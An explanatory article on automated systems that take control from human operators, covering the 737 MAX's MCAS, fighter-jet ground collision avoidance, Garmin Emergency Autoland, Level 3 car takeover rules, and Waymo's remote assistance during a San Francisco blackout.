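An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help, so a computer that takes over from the pilot has to keep flying it. If the computer takes over when it shouldn't, it can crash an aircraft that the pilot could have landed. This happened twice with MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, after Boeing assumed that pilots would correct its errors within seconds. Fighter jets with automatic ground collision avoidance leave the pilot in control until almost the last moment. Garmin's emergency landing system for small and business aircraft can take over when a pilot doesn't respond.

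### MCAS: four seconds to correct the computer

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. In the original design, a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger MCAS, and pilots had no chance to veto the movement before it began. They could reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To keep MCAS from moving it again, pilots had to set two cutout switches.

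The pilots were therefore the backup for the automation, and safety depended on how quickly they could work out what was wrong. Boeing had assumed they would respond in about four seconds, according to CBS News's coverage of a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. The same assumption appeared in federal guidelines, as reported in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

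In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes an email in which one employee told another that "the reaction time was long". Six internal Boeing reports recorded the result, but the company never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing did not change the design or the training in response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

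Under the nuclear industry's rule that every crew must finish in time, a single response this slow would have been enough to reject the assumption, though it doesn't show how long pilots usually take.

The assumption also affected how safe the equipment had to be. Partly because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two more serious classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", bring stricter requirements.

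### The alerts that the tests left out

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reviewed this work after the crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing tested pilots by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

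All three flights that the NTSB examined had these extra alerts. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS moved the stabiliser several times before the captain used the cutout switches to stop it. When he reversed the switches, the problem returned almost immediately, so he used them again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, Lion Air 610. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the pilots corrected it, and about 5 seconds later MCAS acted again. After a pause of almost two minutes while the flaps were out, it acted more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each movement, but not fully in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The pilots kept responding without removing the cause, so a system that checked only whether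 they were still using the controls would not have detected a problem.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the first MCAS movement lasted 9 seconds. The captain started to trim the nose back up about 12 seconds after it began, three times the assumed response time. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that electric trim was on again. MCAS acted once more 5 seconds later, and the nose dropped.

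The two crashes killed 346 people. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but cutting off the power did not return the stabiliser to a safe position. A response time that ends when the pilot flips a switch leaves out the time needed to recover the aircraft.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. Competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and make it harder to choose the right procedure. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could cause, and to develop ways of testing assumptions about how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

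### Fighter jets: pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they are disoriented, have lost track of their height or have blacked out in a hard turn. Older systems warn the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), written by the system's developers, argues that a large further reduction in crashes requires a system that takes control, flies clear of the ground and then hands the aircraft back. The US Air Force put such a system on the F-16 in 2014, and the F-35 received a version in 2019.

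The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency pull-up now. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. Only when the path touches the buffer does the computer roll the wings level and pull the nose up. According to the FAA VAIL Project, which explains a design of this kind, the buffer is only a couple of hundred feet and allows for errors in the map and for the time the computer needs.

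A simplified example shows how late this is. Suppose a jet dives towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. The computer needs 1 second to react and level the wings, and then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity. The height lost in the pull-up is

speed² ÷ acceleration × (1 − cos 30°) = 250² ÷ 40 × 0.134 ≈ 210 metres.

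| Part of the recovery | Height needed |
|---|---|
| Reacting and levelling the wings | 125 m |
| Pulling up | 210 m |
| Buffer (about 200 feet) | 60 m |
| Total | 395 m |

The computer must therefore act at 395 metres, when the jet is 3.2 seconds from the ground. If the pilot needs 3 seconds to notice a warning and respond, the jet drops 375 metres in that time, so the warning has to sound at 770 metres.

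Suppose a pilot dives at a target, planning to pull up at 600 metres. The warning at 770 metres would be a nuisance alert, but the automatic system would never activate. The computer needs almost no response time, so it can wait until after an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up. Waiting this long keeps it from interrupting deliberate low flying, without requiring any information about the pilot's intentions.

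This leaves a very small margin. In the example, the jet descends through the 60-metre buffer in about half a second, and map errors may already use up some of that buffer. If the wings take a second longer to level, the jet hits the ground. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the F-16's recoveries as extremely agile manoeuvres made "at the last second". An airliner carrying passengers couldn't pull up nearly as hard, so its system would have to start pulling up much earlier and would interrupt the pilots more often.

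### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking over the controls during an attack.

The first rule applies when the computer has doubtful information. The FAA VAIL Project explains that the system disables itself if it cannot verify its readings of which way up the aircraft is, because otherwise it might pull the aircraft into the ground. MCAS, by contrast, acted on one faulty sensor even though the other sensor's reading differed by 20 degrees or more. A system that disables itself will miss some crashes it could have prevented. That is easier to accept on a fighter, whose pilot is usually awake and flying, than it would be for a defibrillator.

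The pilot can also override a recovery, so a conscious pilot who sees a reason to keep descending can stop a mistaken activation. An unconscious pilot won't interfere. The override is a weakness when a disoriented pilot is sure that the computer is wrong, because the pilot can then cancel the recovery and crash.

By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16 pilots. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the jet dived while his instructor radioed him to recover. The system pulled the jet up. Such counts are more convincing than a count of defibrillator shocks because the system activates only in the last few seconds, when a pilot who has done nothing is probably about to crash. Some of the pilots may still have been about to pull up on their own.

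### Garmin's questions to a silent pilot

In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for almost four hours before it crashed. That accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, according to The Air Current. In such a case, the system may have hours to act, as long as the autopilot is flying and the fuel lasts, so it has time to check whether the pilot is awake.

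A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* also lists two cases in which the system activates automatically if it checks for pilot input and detects none. The first is after it levels an aircraft that is flying erratically. The second is after an *emergency descent*, in which the autopilot takes the aircraft down to air that people can breathe.

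The emergency descent can begin because the pilot has stopped responding. Cirrus' *Hypoxia Detection and Automatic Descent* (2014), a handbook page for a small propeller aircraft, describes an early version without automatic landing. The system works above about 14,900 feet with the autopilot on. If the pilot has not pressed a key or turned a knob for a set period that depends on the altitude, it starts prompting the pilot.

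| Prompt or action | Time after the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Message: "Are you alert?" | 0 |
| Hypoxia alert with a double chime | 1 min |
| Warning of automatic descent, with a continuous tone | 2 min |
| Descent to 14,000 feet begins | 3 min |

If the pilot has still not taken over after four minutes at 14,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 12,500 feet. Descending is easy to reverse and may revive the pilot. A landing is much harder to undo, so it makes sense that the newer system descends first and checks again for a response before starting to land.

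Three minutes of prompts would be too slow after a loss of pressure. At 25,000 feet, people can typically act for three to five minutes without extra oxygen, according to BGS's *Autoland in Practice*. The system therefore starts the descent immediately, without prompting the pilot, when it detects a pressurisation problem, as AOPA's *Hands off* describes.

The prompts detect a pilot who has stopped responding, but not one who can still respond and no longer thinks clearly. In a 2014 accident, a pilot at about 28,000 feet told controllers that he had an incorrect indication and asked to descend. The FAA's *Socata TMB 700* reports that investigators found signs of oxygen starvation in his radio calls two and a half minutes later. He was still talking, so he might also have been able to press a button to confirm that he was alert.

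### From activation to a stopped aircraft

According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, the pilot has 2 minutes to cancel an automatic activation before Autoland takes control. If somebody presses the button, the delay is between 0 and 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft. The shorter delay is reasonable because a person who presses a guarded emergency button has probably already decided that the pilot needs help.

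The aircraft then normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds while it broadcasts a Mayday call, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and may shut down its engines. It reaches a safe state only at the end of this sequence. The pilot can cancel at any point with the autopilot disconnect button. If a passenger presses it by accident, the screen shows how to restart the system.

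A veto window that stays open until touchdown gives people ample time to cancel, but an unneeded landing can still endanger others. Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or respond to collision-avoidance commands. It may land against the direction of traffic, and it won't abort the landing if the runway is blocked.

Regulators accepted these limits, and lower reliability than they require of airliners' landing systems, because they assumed that nobody on board could fly. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its crew has little chance of ending well. An imperfect landing system greatly improves the passengers' chances in that situation, but it is much less clear that a healthy pilot should use one.

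### Colorado, December 2025: the pilots were awake

The first emergency use of Autoland involved two healthy pilots. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen with no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks and that the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

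King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin confirmed Autoland had never before handled a real emergency from start to finish. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025) reports that the FAA also confirmed the activation and said the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but the operator said this was incorrect. According to the operator, the pilots had decided to leave the system on while they monitored it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator attributed their decision to cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's all-or-nothing design. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account in January 2026, so this explanation of their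 reasoning comes from their employer. But another pilot told AIN that he had heard one of them on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, which supports the claim that at least one was conscious.

Whether the pilots were right to leave Autoland on is less clear. The flight manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the European regulator EASA, advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. However, American rules let a pilot depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilots had an unexplained failure in icy cloud over mountains, so an automatic landing was plausibly safer than cancelling it and starting again by hand. The good outcome doesn't settle the question, because the pilots might have landed just as safely themselves.

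The FAA said it was investigating, and Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland and this was still its only recorded real-world activation. Mistaken activations that continue to a landing therefore seem to be rare. But no real emergency has yet shown that Autoland can save an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, which is the case it was built for.

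### Absent, busy or choosing not to intervene

A pilot who has blacked out cannot respond, so more prompts or a longer window only use up time. The 737 MAX crews were conscious but overloaded. They needed fewer competing alerts, a clear indication of the cause and automation that didn't repeat the same error every few seconds. A timer triggered by pilot inactivity would not have helped them, because they were constantly active.

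If the operator is right, the Colorado pilots understood that Autoland was flying and let it continue. The software could not distinguish this from unconsciousness. Silence is weaker evidence of incapacity here than with the defibrillator, because a pilot who is content with what the automation is doing has no reason to respond.

Because of the mistake, a controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, and the airport closed to other traffic. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. Somebody else replied that the pilots would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency, which meant flying the whole aircraft themselves.

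A third option would be a button that means "pilot conscious, continue landing". It would correct the broadcast and unlock the radios without cancelling the landing. Even if a pilot short of oxygen pressed it in confusion, the aircraft would still land.

Pilots who choose to monitor the system also need to know when to take over. According to The Air Current, the King Air's flight manual describes Autoland only in general terms and doesn't mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. A pilot who doesn't know this might see a vehicle on the runway and wait for the aircraft to climb away.

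## Cars that ask the driver to take over

A car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop if nobody responds, so designers can let it drive itself with a person as backup. In *conditional automation*, also called Level 3, the car does all the driving on certain roads while the driver reads or watches a film, but the driver must take over when the car requests it.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the first international rule for such cars, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

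### Ten seconds from the request to the brakes

The request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The car also turns off any film or game on its own screens. Within 4 seconds the request must become more intense and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because something blocks the road.

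If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a standstill. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, and a manufacturer can choose a longer window. The car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², less than half of what good brakes can do on a dry road. The table shows what this means at three speeds.

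| Speed | Distance during the 10 s | Distance while braking | Time from request to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 14.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 16.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 19.0 s |

When the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask the driver early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h and with the shortest permitted window, it must ask at least 524 metres ahead. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

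The driver can still take over while the car is braking, which adds up to 9 seconds to the response window at 130 km/h. The braking also alerts the driver, and the regulation allows brief, harder jolts to rouse them.

To end a takeover request, the driver has to take control, for example by holding the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors. The car checks for this, and tapping "OK" on a screen is not enough. A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not have understood why the car is handing over control.

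### When the car does not wait

Ten seconds is too long to wait for the driver if a lorry has just dropped its load. The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre whenever braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches that point about 130 metres from a stationary obstacle, or 3.6 seconds before impact. It must then brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver, and may swerve if that is at least as safe. Once the danger is over, the car continues to drive.

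The 10-second window applies only to problems that leave the car able to drive safely for at least that long. A severe failure, such as a loss of the power supply, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, may not leave that much time, so the car may begin to stop at once and brake harder than usual. Manufacturers must declare which failures they treat this way, because the driver then loses the guaranteed 10 seconds.

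### Checking that the driver is available

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. The car issues a warning if it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover.

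Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, just after the car has registered both signs. The warning starts after 30 seconds, the takeover request after 45 and the braking after 55. The car stops after about 64 seconds, having travelled 2.1 kilometres. A ship's watch alarm can take far longer to reach the captain, and the car, unlike the ship, steers around bends and brakes for traffic in the meantime.

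Requiring two signs that the driver is awake is stricter than relying on a motion detector, as some ships do. But a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head, so the check can show that they are awake but not how long they would need to work out what is happening on the road.

### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to different treaties.

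AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, describes both as formally adopted. That is correct for the forum's vote, but the treaty's member countries can still veto Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

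The new rules take a different approach from Regulation 157. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that they prescribe no fixed test procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft global regulation set no single performance figure. This approach suits a wide range of vehicles, but it is harder for an outsider to check than Regulation 157's "earliest 10 seconds".

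Like the older regulation, the new rules require the car to bring itself to a safe condition if a driver on standby fails to respond, according to AUTOCRYPT. The details seem less settled, since Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group proposed changes in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They want the rules to make warnings escalate, suspend films and games, and explicitly require the car to stop if the driver is not engaged when the time runs out. Regulation 157 already contains all three requirements, so the newer text presumably omits them or states them unclearly.

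China has a binding national standard that applies to new models from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so.

### How long drivers take

A manufacturer that must justify its own window needs to know how quickly drivers take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this question. It measures *takeover time* from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

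The broadest figures in the review come from an earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The review describes this as a range of averages across studies, so individual drivers must vary even more. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the same range as if it covered 520 individual takeovers.

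Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer. In one study with a 10-second window, the median response time was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7. Traffic and what the driver was doing both affect response time. Young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, although a third study found no difference by age.

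The estimated share of very slow responses among the older readers depends on how their times were distributed. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.84 seconds. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 in 1,000 would be longer than 10 seconds. If they followed a lognormal distribution, a common curve with a long right tail, the same average and spread would give about 12 in 1,000. A designer can't determine which curve is right from the study's averages and needs the individual times, especially the slowest.

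Most of this research uses simulators. For comparison, the review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean from the literature. Drivers in manufacturers' trials are usually trained staff who are watching the road, while many participants in simulators are busy with a phone call or a video, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary drivers respond faster on real roads.

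Response times also depend on the length of the window. In one experiment, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds to take over, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. People hurry when they have to, so a response time measured with a short window may underestimate how long drivers take with a longer one.

### Can a window be too long?

If the window is too short, drivers brake or swerve too hard, and in the worst case they crash. Many researchers use a 7-second window, but some studies in the review found that this left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation or was too short for most of them.

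A window that is too long could also cause problems, because a driver who sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the window grows and then slowly get worse. They describe this relationship as qualitative and outline experiments that could test it.

The evidence that windows can be too short is good, but the evidence that they can be too long is weak. Of the 11studies in the review's table of examples that recommended a window, eight recommended the longest one they had tested or an even longer one, so they could not have found a point at which more time became harmful. The review cites Huang and Pitts on the danger of false alarms, but they tested only 4 and 7 seconds. One study did test windows of up to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 was acceptable, while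 in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

In the proposed curve, the outcome that gets worse with long windows combines safety, comfort and efficiency, but the review expects safety itself to stay high. A designer who cares mainly about crashes therefore has little reason yet to avoid a 15-second window. The case against a window of several minutes is stronger in principle, because people stop taking a request seriously if nothing happens for most of that time.

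One solution is to give advance notice separately from the request to take over. The car could announce "motorway ends in two minutes" and make the request later, so the driver has time to put down a laptop without learning that takeover requests can wait. One of the October 2026 proposals would clarify that this notice does not start the handover procedure.

### The simulator experiment in Delft

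In a 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues studied the buffer that remains after a driver takes over. At Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while they did a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver then had to change lanes to pass the crash. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

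None of the drivers crashed. Those with 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over were more satisfied, felt less at risk and braked more gently than those with less time. Results for 5 and 6 seconds were almost the same, and the researchers concluded that the benefit levels off in that range.

However, the researchers did not vary the buffer. Every driver had 7 seconds, so a driver with 5 to 6 seconds left was one who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Such drivers may be more skilled, or the situation may have been easy, so giving a slow driver the same buffer might not produce the same result. The experiment also cannot show that longer buffers are worse, because with a 7-second window hardly anyone could have had more than 6 seconds left. On average, drivers at every buffer length said they wanted more time.

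The researchers used these preferences to propose a rule:

window = predicted takeover time + buffer,

where the buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The car would predict the takeover time from information such as the traffic and where the driver is looking.

On average, the rule's error against the drivers' preferred windows was 13% smaller than a fixed 7-second window's. That is a modest improvement over a window that most drivers found too short, and no driver experienced the adjusted windows. A slower driver should not get less time, but under this rule a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds and one with 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A designer would do better to add 6.35 seconds to every driver's predicted time or to smooth out the drop.

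### Applying the rule to a 10-second window

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over, the shortest wait that Regulation 157 normally allows. The table compares this with the windows the Delft rule would give if the car predicted each takeover time perfectly.

| Driver | Takeover time | Window under the rule | Compared with 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across studies | 2.72 s | 9.07 s | 0.93 s to spare |
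| Older drivers who were reading, average | 4.33 s | 9.63 s | 0.37 s to spare |
| Slowest driver in the study with a median of 3.5 s | 6.7 s | 12.0 s | 2.0 s short |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 s | 25.09 s | 15.09 s short |

A ten-second window leaves at least the recommended 5.30-second buffer for anyone who takes over within 4.7 seconds. Under the earlier lognormal curve, about a third of the older readers would take longer than that, although only about 1% would take longer than ten seconds. A designer who checks only whether drivers respond within ten seconds would miss the group left with too short a buffer.

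The two windows differ by more than 3 seconds because they end at different events. In the simulator, the 7 seconds ended at the crash, while under Regulation 157 the 10 seconds end when the car starts to brake. If a car at 100 km/h makes its request as late as the regulation allows before a motorway exit, a driver who takes over after 10 seconds still has 96 metres to the exit, or another 3.5 seconds at full speed. The total of 13.5 seconds is enough for the driver who took 6.7 seconds. By the time a driver who took 19.79 seconds responded, the car would already have stopped, even from 130 km/h.

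For slow drivers, then, safety depends less on the exact length of the window than on where the car stops.

### When stopping creates a new danger

The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest. That could be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A system that works only up to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes, so it may stop in its current lane. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop.

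This threshold makes sense because the danger grows quickly with the speed of the traffic behind. Suppose an approaching driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 48 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped car until it is 100 metres away, a driver travelling at 60 km/h stops in time, but one at 130 km/h hits it at about 100 km/h.

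Drivers directly behind the car get some warning because they see the hazard lights and several seconds of moderate braking. Drivers who arrive a minute later, in the dark or just over a hill, see only a stationary car where they expect moving traffic. A traffic jam can also clear while the car stands in it, so a stop that was safe at 30 km/h becomes dangerous as traffic speeds up.

A car that can change lanes will reach the shoulder only if there is a large enough gap, its sensors are working and the road has a shoulder to stop on. Otherwise, it stops in its lane. The engineering organisation SAE, in a proposal to clarify the guidance on the new UN rules, says that cars must aim to stop in a safe location whether or not they have a standby driver (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A rule probably can't require more than that, because some roads have no safe place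 to stop for kilometres.

The best default depends on why the car made the request. If the driver has fallen asleep and the car is working properly, it can slow down and drive on to the next shoulder or emergency bay. Regulation 157 allows this because the car may brake more gently than the limit it sets. Braking at 2 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 18 seconds and 326 metres, twice the distance the car would have to find a gap if it braked at the limit. If the sensors are failing, each extra metre adds risk, and stopping in the lane may be better. A driver who has had a heart attack also needs the car to stop soon, though preferably where an ambulance crew can work safely.

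After the stop, the car keeps its hazard lights on and does not move again until somebody drives it. That is sensible if the driver wakes up. If the driver is unconscious, the car may stay in a live lane until help arrives, and the regulation's provisions on the stopping manoeuvre do not include a call for help. The case for an automatic call is at least as strong here as it is for an Apple Watch or Garmin's Autoland, because the driver has not responded to 10 seconds of alarms or to a complete stop. A fleet of driverless taxis that stops all at once can block whole streets rather than a single lane.

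## Driverless taxis that wait for remote staff

When a driverless taxi's software can't choose an action with enough confidence, it sends a request to *remote assistance*, staff who look at the scene through the car's cameras and advise it. The wait depends partly on how many other cars have sent requests. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and stalled cars blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

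### How a car asks for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, described how its cars ask remote staff for help in a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could proceed alone. The request goes to an available agent with the right training, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to follow the advice. Agents do not steer the cars or watch those that haven't asked for help.

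Advice arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, according to the letter, and cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. Waymo therefore needs few agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

A waiting car stays in control and can move on if it resolves the question itself. If it loses its connection to the staff, it is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. However, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the main problem in the blackout was a lack of free staff, and that the cars idled while they waited. In effect, the approval window had no useful time limit, and the cars stayed where they were by default when nobody responded.

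Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this default affects how regulators should classify the car. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state without human help. If it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

Other companies told Senator Markey about safer defaults. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The taxi company Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. Both companies described their designs but gave no results from a large emergency. Aurora's default is also easier to carry out beside a freeway than in a crowded junction.

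### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a request to an agent to confirm this choice first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. The blackout caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

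The most detailed timeline comes from the city's transport agency, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.18 pm | Firefighters set out for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo stops it on the way |
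| 5.28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area |
| 5.43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the street near that fire |
| 5.53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car near the fire |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, while city staff ask when its team will reach the ambulance |
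| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, an average of about 5 minutes each. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 pm about a car blocking a fire truck. In June 2025, the city had also needed a text from the mayor to get Waymo to act, after five hotline calls brought no effective response. Escalation that relies on a politician contacting the company is unlikely to work for smaller cities, or when several emergencies happen at once.

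The hotline was meant to let the city bypass the queue of requests from cars, but the blackout overloaded both. An alarm has the same weakness if it shares a sensor with the equipment it checks.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo did so almost three hours after the dispatchers' first calls. Suspending earlier would have reduced the number of cars on the streets, but not immediately, since each car still had to park or return to a depot. That delay may be why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

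### Why "1,500 stalled cars" is wrong

In a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both write that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had 829 cars operating in the area, according to SFMTA. The average was therefore almost two stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

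More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two more. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and thinks the true number is higher because its staff were busy with more urgent work than keeping records.

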